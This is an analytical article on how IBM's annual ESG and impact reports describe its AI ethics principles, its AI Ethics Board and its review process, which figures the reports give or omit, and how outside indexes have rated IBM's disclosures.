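# IBM's AI ethics disclosures in its annual impact and ESG reports

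## The reports and the AI governance they describe

IBM is an American technology company that sells software, consulting and computers, mostly to businesses and governments. It also builds its own artificial intelligence (AI) models, including the Granite family. Every year it publishes a report on its environmental, social and governance (ESG) record. Since the early 2020s, the report has covered IBM's stated principles for keeping its AI ethical and the internal committee responsible for applying them, long known as the AI Ethics Board. Much of the detail about how the committee works is elsewhere on IBM's website.

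### A voluntary series that keeps changing form

IBM publishes these reports voluntarily and separately from its financial annual report. In its 2023 ESG report, IBM said that it regularly assesses which topics are important to its stakeholders, but that these assessments are not determinations of "materiality" as securities law defines the word. In US law, roughly, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and a company that misstates such a fact to investors can be liable. IBM therefore does not concede that technology ethics is material in this legal sense by giving the subject two pages. IBM used almost the same words in its 2022 report and in a footnote to its *Data Summary* for 2024.

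Outside standards only loosely constrain what the reports contain. IBM lists several, including the Global Reporting Initiative, a widely used set of sustainability reporting standards, but the 2023 report says IBM "considers" them and the 2024 tables call them "voluntary". For both years, IBM also said it was carrying out a "double materiality" assessment, which is a legal requirement under the EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive. This assessment covers how social and environmental matters affect a company and how the company affects them.

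The series has changed its name and format several times. The 2020 edition was still called the *Corporate Responsibility Report 2020*, and it combined broad themes with short stories about projects. IBM switched to the title "ESG Report" for 2021 and kept it for 2022 and 2023, with "IBM Impact" as a brand name on the cover. For 2024, IBM published the main text as a set of web pages, the 2024 Impact Report, and put the tables in the separate Data Summary. For 2025, the figures are on a web page, IBM's *Data and Policies*, and the prose is on topic pages such as IBM's *Skills and talent development*.

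It is unclear whether a 2025 Impact Report also exists as a document. In the 2024 tables, IBM repeatedly refers readers to the 2024 Impact Report, but in the 2025 tables it refers to no such report. On its *Energy and emissions* page, IBM describes an outside check of 2025 environmental metrics "disclosed on our website", again without naming a report. IBM's list of *Social impact press releases*, which runs from October 2025 to September 2026, includes no announcement of one. This is weak evidence, because although IBM announced the 2023 report in a press release, the same list has no release for the 2024 report, which certainly exists. Most likely, the web pages have replaced the report for 2025, but IBM does not say on them that it has ended the series, so it is too early to conclude that the report has been dropped.

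### The principles and the people who apply them

IBM bases its AI ethics on three Principles for Trust and Transparency. It says it announced them in 2018, and in its Corporate Responsibility Report for 2017 it described them as a formal version of decades of practice. In the 2023 wording, the first principle is that the purpose of AI is "to augment human intelligence", which means supporting people's judgement rather than replacing it. The second is that data and insights "belong to their creator", so a client who runs its data through IBM's systems keeps its claim to the data and the resulting insights. The third is that technology must be "transparent and explainable".

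Below the principles, IBM sets out five Pillars of Trust, the properties it wants its AI systems to have: explainability, fairness, robustness, transparency and privacy. The 2023 report gives each a single sentence. Some of these are requirements (AI "must be secure and robust") and some are closer to observations. The one for fairness, for example, is that AI, properly calibrated, can help people make fairer choices, which sets no condition for a system to meet. None of the pillars comes with a test or a threshold, so a business unit could not tell from them alone whether a product passes, and the outcome depends heavily on who interprets them.

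IBM set up its AI Ethics Board in 2019. The board is a committee of senior staff, separate from the company's board of directors. IBM has described it differently from year to year. In the 2020 report, IBM called it a "central, cross-disciplinary body" that supported ethics review and decisions on everything from research to products. The technology ethics section of the 2021 report did not name it. In 2022, IBM wrote that a "corporate advisory committee" steered the board and that "focal points" in the business units supported it. A year later, IBM's description no longer mentioned the advisory committee and said that a "diverse set of senior leaders" steered the board.

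*Reflecting on the Five-Year Anniversary of IBM's AI Ethics Board* (IBM, 2024), a November 2024 paper outside the annual series, states that a Policy Advisory Committee of IBM's most senior leaders oversees the Board. The committee comes first in a list of four "core roles" that IBM took from a case study by the research firm Gartner. According to Security Intelligence, a website that IBM runs, the committee sets the company's aims on regulation and public policy, and its strategy on privacy, data and technology ethics.

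IBM also named the Board's co-chairs in the 2024 paper, which it had not done in its passages on the Board in the 2020, 2022 and 2023 reports. They were Christina Montgomery, the chief privacy and trust officer, and Francesca Rossi, the global leader for AI ethics. Six other members appear in the paper, all IBM executives or researchers. They include Ritika Gunnar, who manages the data and AI software products, and Justina Nixon-Saintil, the chief impact officer. According to the 2023 report, the chief impact officer runs the ESG function and reports to the head of marketing and communications. Insiders know the products and have the standing to get them changed, but IBM names no outside members, and at least one person who helps judge its AI also leads the function that coordinates its ESG work.

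The Board's administrative home is the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology, which was called the Chief Privacy Office until shortly before the 2023 report came out. IBM attributed the new name to the AI rules that it and its clients would soon have to meet. The other main part of IBM's AI governance, the Integrated Governance Program, also grew out of its privacy work. In the 2021 report, IBM described how three years of preparation for the EU's data protection regulation had led it to build privacy controls directly into its systems and business processes, so that each new law would take less work to comply with. It called this "continuous compliance". According to its 2024 account, IBM then expanded the privacy program into the Integrated Governance Program and applied the same method to AI.

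In the 2023 report, IBM discusses the program under data privacy, some pages away from the AI Ethics Board, and gives one concrete use of it, a clearance procedure for data and models that IBM used "extensively" in creating the Granite models. Montgomery (2024) made the same connection in an article that April. In the anniversary paper, IBM added that the program includes an "AI Baseline", a list of principles common to various regulations and voluntary commitments, to which the Board contributes. It seems that the program keeps track of data, models and legal duties across the company, while the Board judges whether a particular use fits IBM's principles.

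### How a proposed use of AI goes through review

In its annual reports for 2020 to 2023, IBM discloses that the Board exists and brings the principles into "business and product decision-making". Starting with the 2022 report, IBM adds that people called focal points support the Board. In the November 2024 paper, IBM describes the order of events when someone at the company proposes a new use of AI, and names the process the Tech Ethics Use Case Assessment.

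IBM's review starts in the business unit, where AI Ethics Focal Points are the first people to contact about an ethical concern. IBM also expects them to look for problems "proactively". The assessment covers what type of data went into the technology, who will use it and where, and whether it could have a harmful, unintended use. Suppose a team wants a tool to rank job applicants. The Focal Point would presumably ask whether the team had used past hiring decisions to develop it, in which countries managers would use it, and whether a manager might later use the same scores to choose whom to lay off.

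The Focal Point can deal with the risks of an individual case or refer the project to the AI Ethics Board "as necessary". IBM does not explain in the paper what makes a referral necessary. This is a large gap, because the Board never sees the cases that a Focal Point settles alone. Outsiders cannot tell whether the Board sees most of the doubtful cases or a handful.

The only accounts of what happens in front of the Board are remarks by its members. In an anniversary post by IBM, Jon Lester, a vice president for human resources technology who was about to join the Board, recalled presenting to it several times. He valued its advice for helping to ensure that "humans will continue to make decisions about humans". Christina Shim, IBM's chief sustainability officer, told Technology Magazine (2025) that members have "really robust discussions" before they feel good about the recommendations they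 put forward, and that they ask, among other things, whether IBM wants to stand behind what is proposed. "Recommendations" is a weaker word than "decision-making", the term IBM uses for the Board's mission, but neither word makes clear whether the Board can stop a project that a business unit wants.

The final step is to set guardrails, which are conditions on how people may build or use the system. In the 2024 paper, IBM describes the assessment in terms of guardrails and mitigating risks, and does not mention refusal as a possible result. Refusals may still happen. IBM withdrew its general-purpose facial recognition software in 2020, and its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said so in that year's report, though he did not connect the decision to the Board.

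One annual report follows a single case, the Digital Health Pass, a digital credential IBM was developing in 2020 to let people show their health status during the COVID-19 pandemic. IBM wrote that it consulted the Board "from the earliest conceptual stages" and that reviews were continuing as the product went into use. The worry was that a generic vaccine passport could expose private information or exclude some people. IBM's version therefore shared personal information only with the individual's consent, and the company said it had designed the pass so that everyone could benefit. The case is useful evidence that the Board looked at real products early in their development. It is weaker evidence that the Board influenced them, since IBM does not say what the Board changed, and the consent rule may have been in the plan before the Board saw it. The technology ethics sections of the next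 three reports contain no comparable case.

### New names and new wording by 2026

IBM has renamed its AI Ethics Board the Responsible Technology Board, but does not say when. The Board still had its old name in November 2024. Shim was still calling it "the Ethics Board" in a June 2025 interview, but may well have been using the old name out of habit. By mid-February 2026, IBM had edited an older anniversary article to say that the Board was "now named" the Responsible Technology Board. The edited article also uses the new name retroactively, referring to the Responsible Technology Board's fifth anniversary.

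The Board's remit has changed less than its name. IBM says the Board oversees AI "and other emerging technologies", and gives quantum computing as an example on its current page about responsible technology. But IBM was already referring to AI "and other technologies" in 2020. The principles and pillars changed more visibly in 2026.

| | 2023 ESG report | 2026 web page |
|---|---|---|
| First principle | "The purpose of AI is to augment human intelligence" | "The purpose of Technology is to augment human capabilities" |
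| Second principle | "Data and insights belong to their creator" | "Technology should be based on responsible data governance" |
| Third principle | "Technology must be transparent and explainable" | "Technology should be open and transparent" |
| Explainability | "Good design does not sacrifice transparency in creating a seamless experience" | No longer a pillar; explanations now come under transparency |
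| Fairness | "Properly calibrated, AI can assist humans in making fairer choices" | Renamed "Fairness and Human Value Alignment"; systems should also avoid hateful content and harmful actions |
| Robustness | AI "must be secure and robust" | Systems should cope with abnormal inputs, cyberattacks and unpredictable behaviour by other AI systems, and be accurate |
| Transparency | "the best way to promote transparency is through disclosure" | Users should know when they are dealing with an AI system; information should reach "relevant stakeholders" |
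| Privacy | "AI systems must prioritize and safeguard consumers' privacy and data rights" | Much the same, extended to what AI systems produce and do, with respect for copyright added |

IBM weakened the second principle the most. It replaced "Data and insights belong to their creator", an ownership claim that a client could quote back at IBM in a dispute, with "Responsible data governance", a standard of conduct that IBM largely defines for itself. The new privacy pillar keeps some of the old idea by mentioning copyright and other intellectual property, but avoiding infringement is a narrower commitment than promising that the creator owns the insights. In the third principle, IBM changed "must" to "should" and removed "explainable".

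The 2026 pillars are mostly more specific than the sentences they replaced, so the rewrite is not wholly a retreat. For example, one can check whether users are told that they are dealing with an AI system, but not whether good design has sacrificed transparency. The additions on harmful actions and on the behaviour of other AI systems also suit AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. IBM has also added three "impact dimensions" (human agency, societal wellbeing and environmental sustainability), each with a one-sentence aspiration.

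Betsy Greytok has replaced Montgomery as co-chair alongside Rossi. On the 2026 page, she and Rossi compare governance to the brakes on a car, which are there to let the driver go faster. IBM still presents the Integrated Governance Program there as a way to put the principles into practice. The page doesn't mention Focal Points or the steps of a use-case review, so the 2024 paper is still the fullest public description of how the process works.

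### Oversight by the company's directors

IBM's board of directors sits at the top of this structure. In the 2023 report it had thirteen members, twelve of them independent of the company. The directors do much of their oversight through three committees, and IBM stated which of these dealt with AI ethics only in its 2021 report, where it wrote that the Audit Committee examines financial and audit risks, "including those related to cyber, privacy, and AI ethics". The equivalent line in the 2022 report covered only cybersecurity. By 2023 IBM described the Audit Committee's part in ESG as overseeing the controls on published data and compliance with the law, and it assigned social responsibility and "other environmental, social and governance matters" to the Directors and Corporate Governance Committee. IBM's current page, *Responsible business governance*, describes nearly the same arrangement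 and does not mention AI.

The directors may well discuss AI ethics regularly under one of these broad headings, but IBM no longer says which committee is responsible for it. The executives' ESG steering committee, which met monthly in 2023 and included the chief privacy and trust officer, now has a slightly different name and, at least on paper, meets quarterly.

In its 2023 report, IBM traces responsibility for cybersecurity from the directors and their Audit Committee, through an advisory committee of senior vice presidents, to the chief information security officer and then to a security officer in each business area. The AI ethics structure has similar layers, with Focal Points in the business units, the AI Ethics Board above them, and the Policy Advisory Committee above that. But in the report's pages on technology ethics, IBM does not say who takes concerns from the Policy Advisory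 Committee to the directors.

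## What the reports count and what they omit

A company can describe its AI ethics work with activity figures and outcome figures. Activity figures count what the company did, such as how many suppliers it trained or how many proposed AI uses it reviewed. Outcome figures measure the results, such as how many of those uses it refused or changed, or how many systems caused harm after release. Activity can grow without having any effect. For example, a company could review 500 proposed uses in a year and approve them all unchanged. That could mean the reviewers were too lenient or the proposals were harmless, so a reader would usually want both kinds of figure and some explanation.

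An outside firm can check either kind. In a limited assurance engagement, the firm mostly asks questions and looks for implausible numbers, then reports whether it noticed anything wrong. In a full audit, the firm tests more of the underlying evidence and states its opinion that the figures are right.

Every AI ethics figure in the table below either measures an activity or is a target for one. IBM reports no outside check of these figures.

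| Year | Figure on AI or technology ethics | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None in the passage on the AI Ethics Board | – |
| 2021 | Goal: train 1,000 ecosystem partners in technology ethics by the end of 2022 | Target for activity |
| 2021 | 26 projects chosen for over $500,000 in funding from a technology ethics lab that IBM founded with the University of Notre Dame | Activity |
| 2022 | More than 1,000 ecosystem partners trained | Activity |
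| 2023 | More than 600 technology suppliers trained, towards a goal of 1,000 by 2025 | Activity |
| 2024 | None in the Data Summary | – |
| 2025 | None in the tables on the Data and Policies page | – |

### The training goals

The first goal, in IBM's *2021 ESG Report*, was for 1,000 ecosystem partners to take part in training that included technology ethics by the end of 2022. Ecosystem partners are, roughly, the firms that sell IBM's technology or build on it. IBM confirms in a web article, *For the planet and people*, that it exceeded this target, but doesn't say by how much. In 2023 it announced the second goal, for technology suppliers, and it had trained more than 600 of them by the end of that year. IBM described this goal as "on track" in its press release.

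The final result is harder to find. IBM's November 2024 paper on the Board's anniversary still gave the figure for the end of 2023. IBM's tables for 2024 and for 2025, the year of the deadline, have no row for supplier training in technology ethics. The prose of the 2024 Impact Report may include a later count, since the 2024 tables link to its section on responsible technology.

IBM did publish final figures for some other goals due in 2025. It reported investing $283.9 million in apprenticeships and similar programs against a goal of $250 million, and getting 84.5% of its electricity from renewable sources against a goal of 75%. But the 2025 tables have no row for the supplier training goal, or for a goal IBM set in 2020 to direct 15% of its spending with diverse suppliers to Black-owned firms by 2025. That share was about 8.5% in 2023. I can't say with any confidence whether IBM met the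 spending goal, but it probably met the training goal, since it trained over 600 suppliers in about a year and had up to two more years to train the remaining 400.

### What the supplier count leaves open

IBM worked with more than 10,000 suppliers of hardware, software and services in 2023, according to its *2023 ESG Report*. The 600 it trained were around 6% of that total. But the goal covers only "technology suppliers", and the report does not give their number, so the 600 could be a small fraction of them or most of them.

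It is also unclear when a supplier counts as trained. One employee may have taken an online module, or a whole engineering team may have taken a course. For its general ethics and integrity education, IBM counted people instead, and reported reaching over 34,000 representatives of partners and suppliers in 2021. That figure covers education about business conduct, so adding it to the technology ethics counts would be misleading.

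The best clue to what the training covers is in the 2024 paper, where IBM writes that it teaches partners about AI ethics as part of its "Integrity Courses and Integrity Education". This suggests that the training is a unit within a broader compliance course. The paper doesn't give a syllabus, course length or pass rate. On its web page about the 2023 report, IBM repeats the count of 600 and then moves on to supplier diversity. Neither source describes anything a supplier did differently after the training.

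IBM requires its direct suppliers to follow the code of the Responsible Business Alliance, an industry group, on matters such as working hours and safety, and it does publish outcome figures on their compliance. IBM reported that 82 full audits in 2023 found 664 breaches of the code. Auditors also revisited 48 suppliers that had drawn up plans to correct earlier failings. Conformance had improved by 85%, and 44% of these suppliers met the code in full. A comparable figure for technology ethics might be the share of trained suppliers that later began testing their AI products for bias.

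### Figures that are easy to mistake for AI ethics training

IBM publishes several large training numbers, but none is a count of employees trained in AI ethics. The first is the 100% participation IBM reported for its Business Conduct Guidelines program in 2023, as in 2021. Participants certify each year that they understand the company's code of conduct. The report's description of the program does not mention AI.

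Total learning hours cover every subject. Employees logged 20.67 million hours in 2025, an average of 80 per regular full-time employee, and the IBM tables do not divide them by topic. On its page about skills for the same year, IBM stresses training in AI, but gives no number for AI ethics there either.

The third figure is the number of "learners trained in AI", which reached 1.5 million by the end of 2025, up from 0.5 million a year earlier. IBM lists it under community development because these are mainly people outside the company who use its free courses. Some will have studied ethics, since IBM offers courses on it through the same program, but the total does not show how many.

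IBM states in the 2024 paper that all its employees receive AI ethics education through required annual training, and that those who want more can earn a badge. If so, the number of employees trained would add little, because it would be close to the size of the workforce, around 270,000 that year. It would be more useful to know how many earned the badge, how long the required part takes, or how well employees did on a test, but the paper doesn't include any of this.

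### An AI goal and a water goal

The table of goals near the front of the 2023 report shows the difference between activity and outcome most clearly. One goal is to "prepare our company and clients for responsible AI adoption" in line with IBM's principles. IBM marked it "achieved in 2023." As evidence, it noted that it had released watsonx.governance, a software toolkit for managing AI systems, and had led the creation of the AI Alliance, a group of more than seventy companies and academic institutions that promotes open AI development.

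Both may well help companies use AI responsibly, but the goal sets no numerical target or test, so almost any substantial product or partnership could have met it. Releasing a toolkit also does not show how many clients use it or whether those clients catch more problems. Because IBM sells the toolkit, it met an ethics goal partly by launching a commercial product.

The next page of the table lists a goal to reduce water withdrawals year on year at larger IBM sites in regions short of water. In 2023 withdrawals rose by 3.4%, and IBM marked the goal "not achieved". IBM attributed the rise to employees returning to the office, which is arguably harmless, but the goal depended only on whether withdrawals fell. A year later, IBM's tables showed a reduction of 0.1%, just enough to meet the goal.

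IBM could have given the AI goal a similar test, such as requiring an ethics review of every new AI product before launch. According to IBM's 2024 paper, its AI Ethics Board has already published key performance indicators for judging whether AI supports human work, along with examples of their use. The 2024 and 2025 tables include no results for these indicators.

In the 2025 tables, IBM replaced the yearly water test with a five-year goal to conserve 500,000 cubic meters of water at its research and manufacturing sites. A company can change a measurable goal, but readers can see the change and compare the two measures.

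### The shrinking governance tables

The tables at the back of the 2023 report included a few governance numbers, such as the directors' average tenure and the number of independent directors, but none on AI. In the 2024 Data Summary, the governance table consists of links and short statements. By 2025 a single row remained, listing the number of countries IBM operates in (175), which is a measure of the company's size rather than its governance.

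The environmental table for 2025 has more than 40 rows, many with five years of data. The measures include nitrogen oxide emissions, the share of hazardous waste that IBM recycles and the efficiency of its data centers. Footnotes explain the methods. For 2024, IBM's estimate of the emissions from clients' use of its products jumped from 297,000 to 2,213,000 metric tons. According to a note, IBM had started to count emissions over the hardware's whole expected life instead of one year, and had changed other assumptions too. Without the note, a reader might think the products had become seven times as polluting. The count of 600 suppliers has no comparable definition.

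The tables also lost detail on subjects other than AI ethics. The supplier audit results from 2023 are missing from the next two sets of tables, and in 2024 IBM replaced them with a link to a web page. IBM seems to have cut back its tables on governance and suppliers generally, while keeping the environmental ones detailed.

### What the reporting standards asked for

The reporting standards may be part of the explanation. In its 2023 and 2024 tables, IBM labelled rows with codes from the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) and from the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) standards for software and IT services. The SASB codes in the 2023 tables are on rows about energy, water, privacy and security, the workforce, competition law and disruptions to service. No row in either year is about AI ethics, and none of the codes requires one. Judging by how IBM applied them, neither set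 of standards required a company to report how many AI uses it reviewed or refused. The 2025 tables do not cite either set.

One GRI item, on "critical concerns" that reach a company's highest governing body, could have captured a serious AI problem indirectly. At IBM, that body is the board of directors, not the AI Ethics Board. IBM responded in 2023 that it "does not publicly disclose the total number and nature" of these concerns, and gave no reason. The 2024 tables omit the item.

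The closest IBM comes to reporting outcomes for its products is in the row on customer health and safety. There it wrote that in the past three years it had not experienced "controversies" about the safety of its products, or paid fines or settlements over it. IBM may have had AI partly in mind, because it referred readers to the report's page on technology ethics for more detail. It repeated the statement for 2024. A critic could try to disprove the claim, but it is narrow, because an AI tool that ranked job applicants unfairly might never cause what IBM would call a safety controversy.

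### What outsiders have checked

In its 2021 report, IBM said that third parties had not assured the report's information "except where noted". For 2023 and 2024, it described one outside check, a limited assurance engagement covering its greenhouse gas emissions and the data and calculations behind them. The assurance note in the 2025 tables instead refers to a review of "certain metrics", but IBM attaches it to the greenhouse gas figures and links to a greenhouse gas statement.

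IBM is therefore the only source for the supplier training count. There is no particular reason to doubt the figure, and an outside firm could check it at little expense by comparing a sample of the claimed suppliers with attendance records. That would confirm that the training took place, but not that it worked.

### Reviews, refusals and incidents

The most informative numbers about the AI Ethics Board would be how many proposed uses it reviewed and how many it refused or sent back for changes. These counts were not found in the Board's passage in the 2020 report, the technology ethics sections of the 2021 and 2023 reports, or the tables for 2023, 2024 and 2025. Those sections and tables also contain no count of Board meetings or AI incidents. The 2024 paper includes none of these totals.

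Outsiders cannot learn how many cases the Board has reviewed, but IBM clearly keeps records from which it could compile at least some of the missing figures. In a December 2023 post introducing Gartner's case study of its AI governance, IBM wrote that the Board makes the results of its reviews available to all employees. According to Security Intelligence, internal guidance also draws on cases the Board has already reviewed and lists AI uses that require its approval. The list suggests that Focal Points do not always decide whether a case goes to the Board, and the need for approval implies that the Board can refuse it.

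At least one refusal is public, though not through the annual reports. A news story in Claims Journal (2021), based on interviews with the AI ethics chiefs of Google, Microsoft and IBM, reported that IBM had rejected a client's request for an advanced facial recognition system. It also reported that panels of executives or other leaders had made such decisions at all three companies. This is better evidence of a working review process than any of the training counts, because IBM turned down a paying client, but a single case doesn't show how often IBM does so.

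### Why a company might withhold the counts

IBM does not explain the missing review counts in the 2023 report or the 2024 paper. It does explain why it withholds some related information, writing in the 2023 tables that it discloses breaches of laws and regulations only when they are material under US accounting and securities rules. IBM may apply the same standard to AI reviews, but it has not said so.

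Client confidentiality is another possible reason, since some of the uses under review are presumably clients' projects. That is a good reason to withhold case files but a weak reason to withhold totals, because a statement that the Board reviewed, for example, 200 uses and changed 40 would not identify any client. Even a single refusal can become public without the client's name, as the facial recognition story in Claims Journal shows.

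Totals can mislead, however. A rise in refusals might mean that the Board had become stricter or that business units were proposing riskier projects. A low number might only mean that the Focal Points had settled many cases before they reached the Board. IBM faced a similar problem in 2023, when the number of breaches in its supplier audits rose. It published the number and explained that most of the increase came from a change in the audit method. It could also publish totals for AI reviews and explain which cases reach the Board.

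A more serious worry is that disclosure could change behaviour. If outsiders treated every refusal as a sign of trouble, business units might avoid bringing doubtful projects to the Board, or the Board might hesitate to refuse them. Lawyers might also object that a count of uses changed because of bias would invite questions about products already on sale. IBM could reduce these pressures by combining several years in one total, or by publishing only the number of uses it approved with conditions, since conditional approval carries less stigma than refusal.

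## How raters and researchers have assessed IBM's disclosures

A company can publish details of an AI model, such as its training data, the computing power behind it and its test results, while saying little about how it governs AI, such as which uses it reviewed and what it decided. If IBM published every dataset behind its Granite models, outsiders could look for pirated books in the data, but they still wouldn't know whether the AI Ethics Board had ever refused a tool for ranking job applicants.

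IBM's best result by far is for openness about its models, which doesn't measure its AI ethics as a whole.

### A record score for model transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run from Stanford University, scores how much developers disclose about their foundation models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) graded thirteen companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the three editions so far. The average was 40.69. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, came second with 72, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

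| Part of the index | What it covers | IBM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | Data, computing power and cost of building the model | 34 of 34 | 9.2 |
| Model | The model's properties, abilities, risks and release | 28 of 30 | 13.8 |
| Downstream | Use after release, monitoring, usage policies and accountability | 33 of 36 | 17.8 |

IBM's score rose from 64 in 2024, when the average was 58, to 95. The two years are only roughly comparable, because the Stanford team kept just 9 indicators unchanged and wrote 55 new ones. But the team also made several of the old indicators stricter, and seven of the nine companies it graded in both years lost points, which makes IBM's 31-point gain more impressive.

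Much of what IBM disclosed is specific. It was the only company to name the sources of its licensed data, and the only one to release code for training and running its model. It put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, including $4 million for processing data and $2 million for the final pre-training run. IBM lost two points in the model section, and no other company earned either of them. It lost one for not reporting how far the training data overlapped with the test questions, which matters because a model can do well on questions it has already seen. It lost the other for not letting outsiders reproduce its tests of safety measures.

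The scorers award points for disclosure regardless of what the company discloses, so a company could in principle score highly while admitting to poor practices. Stanford CRFM, the research center that hosts the index, published IBM's answers and the score for each in its *IBM Transparency Report*. IBM received the point for detection after stating that it has no way of detecting text generated by Granite. It also received a point for stating that it does not work with governments on testing Granite after release.

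IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* correctly presents the score as a measure of transparency, but its title describes the result more broadly. IBM also cited the score in 2026 when it opposed a shareholder proposal on AI bias.

### The few questions about governance

Only three of the 100 indicators are under "Accountability". They cover oversight before release, whistleblower protection and commitments to governments, and IBM earned all three points. A company could earn the oversight point either by disclosing that it has a body that reviews its models before release and giving some description of the body's scope, or by disclosing that it has no such body.

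IBM named its AI Ethics Board and wrote that the Board reviews Granite models, including proposed features, and gives the technical teams feedback before release. This is useful because Granite is one of IBM's most important products. But IBM gave no example of a feature that changed because of this feedback, and it did not say whether the Board can hold back a release. In its sample answer for this indicator, Stanford did describe an imaginary board's authority, stating that the board's recommendations "are not binding".

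The index's indicator on enforcing rules for customers comes closest to covering the missing review figures. IBM bars customers of watsonx.ai, its platform for building AI applications, from using its models for purposes including mass surveillance and racial profiling. It told Stanford that it may suspend customers who break the rules, but it does not publish how often this happens, and it lost the point. Even a full answer would have covered only customers who broke the rules after gaining access, not projects that IBM's own reviewers turned down, so IBM could have scored 100 without publishing any figures on the Board's reviews.

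IBM received full marks for monitoring after release, including a point for its policy on reporting misuse. The policy covers "critical" misuse, meaning use that causes material harm in the real world, and IBM's executives decide what counts as material. The company "may" then disclose the incident. Outsiders therefore know how to report misuse, but not how many reports IBM has received or how it dealt with them.

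In one of its answers, IBM mentions that it gave an outside audit firm, Schellman, access to Granite's training data as part of an audit for certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. Such an audit mainly checks whether a company has suitable procedures and follows them, so it is better evidence about governance than a count of trained suppliers. It would not normally tell the public how many uses the company had refused.

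### Who supplied the answers

IBM and six other companies wrote their own reports, and the Stanford team prepared reports for the remaining six from public information. Companies that wrote their own scored about twice as high on average, partly because they could use the report to publish facts that outsiders would not have found. Wan and colleagues note that almost every IBM answer copied the format of the sample answers. Some of IBM's 95 points reflect its willingness to complete the report.

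Writing its own report cannot fully explain IBM's higher score, because Google and OpenAI also wrote theirs and scored only 41 and 35. Whatever IBM's motive, the facts it supplied are now public.

Two members of the team independently scored each answer on whether it contained what the indicator required, and they agreed 89.4% of the time. Their method did not include checking a company's statements against its internal records, so a high score is weaker evidence than an audit would be. The index lists Granite 3.3 as the model under review, but IBM's figure for training compute is for the earlier Granite 3.0. This may not matter if the later version needed little extra training, but IBM's answer on compute doesn't make clear whether that was the case.

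Wan and colleagues disclose that the institute hosting the index has partnerships with IBM and Google, and they say these did not affect the results. Google's middling score makes their claim more plausible. None of the researchers lists a past or present job at IBM.

The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that a firm building a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it wants to know what went into the model. This might also explain why IBM is much more open about Granite than about the Board. A bank choosing a model has a commercial reason to ask about its training data, but little reason to ask how many unrelated projects IBM refused.

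### Commitments to the White House

IBM also earned an FMTI point for listing its commitments to governments. It named seven, including a set of voluntary AI commitments it made to the White House in September 2023. The list doesn't show whether IBM kept them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that IBM had kept its White House commitments.

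Four researchers broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and graded 16 companies on them, using only documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also worked on the FMTI, which uses a similar method.

IBM met 16 of the 30 indicators, or 53%, the same as the average. It ranked seventh, behind the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI and Google. IBM received four of these points by default, for marking AI-generated audio and images, which its main models do not produce. Without those four indicators, it would have met 12 of 26, or 46%, though several other companies also received default points.

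IBM did well at public reporting, with six of seven points, and badly on three other commitments, where it got none:

- **Red-teaming**, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. IBM had used both volunteers from its staff and an outside company, but Wang and colleagues found too little public detail about what the tests covered.
- **Security of model weights**, the numbers that a model learns in training. This failure matters less for IBM than for most companies, since it releases Granite's weights to the public anyway. The commitment was about weights that a company keeps to itself or has not yet released.
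- **Rewards for outsiders who report flaws.** This result may be out of date. In its 2025 answers to Stanford CRFM, IBM said it would launch a bounty program for Granite that summer.

A zero in this study means the researchers did not find enough public evidence. IBM may have done some of the work without describing it. In that case, it failed to disclose the work, but its safety practices were not necessarily deficient.

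One indicator, whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, bears directly on governance. To earn the point, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection earned it. Google qualified because its trust and safety team carries out ethics reviews before products launch.

IBM did not qualify. In explaining why, Wang and colleagues mention IBM's watsonx.governance product but not its AI Ethics Board, which also reviews AI before launch. IBM could fairly object that they overlooked the most relevant body, but their decision is defensible because IBM's public accounts leave the Board's authority unclear. Reasonable scorers could disagree, and the two who graded each indicator initially agreed only 75.6% of the time. The Board did earn IBM a point in the FMTI, which required only a description.

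### A human rights index built on IBM's own words

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025), a non-profit that tracks companies' human rights conduct, collected IBM's policies for an index of US companies. For each topic, its researchers recorded what they found as of July 2025 and linked to the source, usually one of IBM's own web pages or policies. IBM's entry gives no overall score.

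Under "Responsible AI", the index reproduces IBM's three Principles for Trust and Transparency and a few lines of promotional text about helping clients adopt AI. It does not test whether IBM follows the principles, mention the AI Ethics Board or describe any cases. Elsewhere, the researchers used IBM's 2023 ESG report as evidence of how the company consults stakeholders and reports on human rights, but they did not cite the report's pages on technology ethics.

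This makes the index poor evidence of IBM's practice but more useful as a dated record of its promises, which fits the index's stated purpose of tracking changes in commitments. In July 2025, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quoted IBM's principle that data and insights "belong to their creator". IBM's responsible technology page now has weaker wording. The quotation suggests that IBM made the change after July 2025, unless it had left an old page online.

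The index records gaps as well as company statements. For example, its researchers found no evidence that IBM had publicly supported laws requiring companies to check for human rights and environmental harm. They recorded no comparable gap for AI, probably because a published set of principles was enough to fill that entry.

### Two case studies made with IBM's cooperation

In 2021 the World Economic Forum and Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics published a case study of IBM's approach to responsible technology. Ganapini (2021) summarized it in *Responsible Use of Technology* for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute and disclosed that she was working with an IBM research team led by Francesca Rossi, the Board's co-chair. The study and the summary are therefore both friendly to IBM, but they contain details that IBM's annual reports leave out.

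According to Ganapini, IBM set out to create a board that would "discuss, advise and guide (eventually govern)" the ethical development and use of AI by both IBM and its clients. The wording implies that the Board began as an adviser and that IBM meant to give it more authority later, but it does not establish whether or when that happened.

The case study also connects IBM's Pillars of Trust to software. AI Fairness 360, a toolkit for detecting bias, supports the fairness pillar, and there are similar tools for explainability, robustness and transparency. These tools make the pillars seem less abstract because a team can at least measure bias, though it must still decide how much is acceptable.

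Ganapini praised IBM for taking the lead among private companies, but argued that companies can be fully trustworthy only alongside clear laws, an informed public and independent oversight, such as audits. Her view that a company's own governance is not enough is notable because she has ties to IBM.

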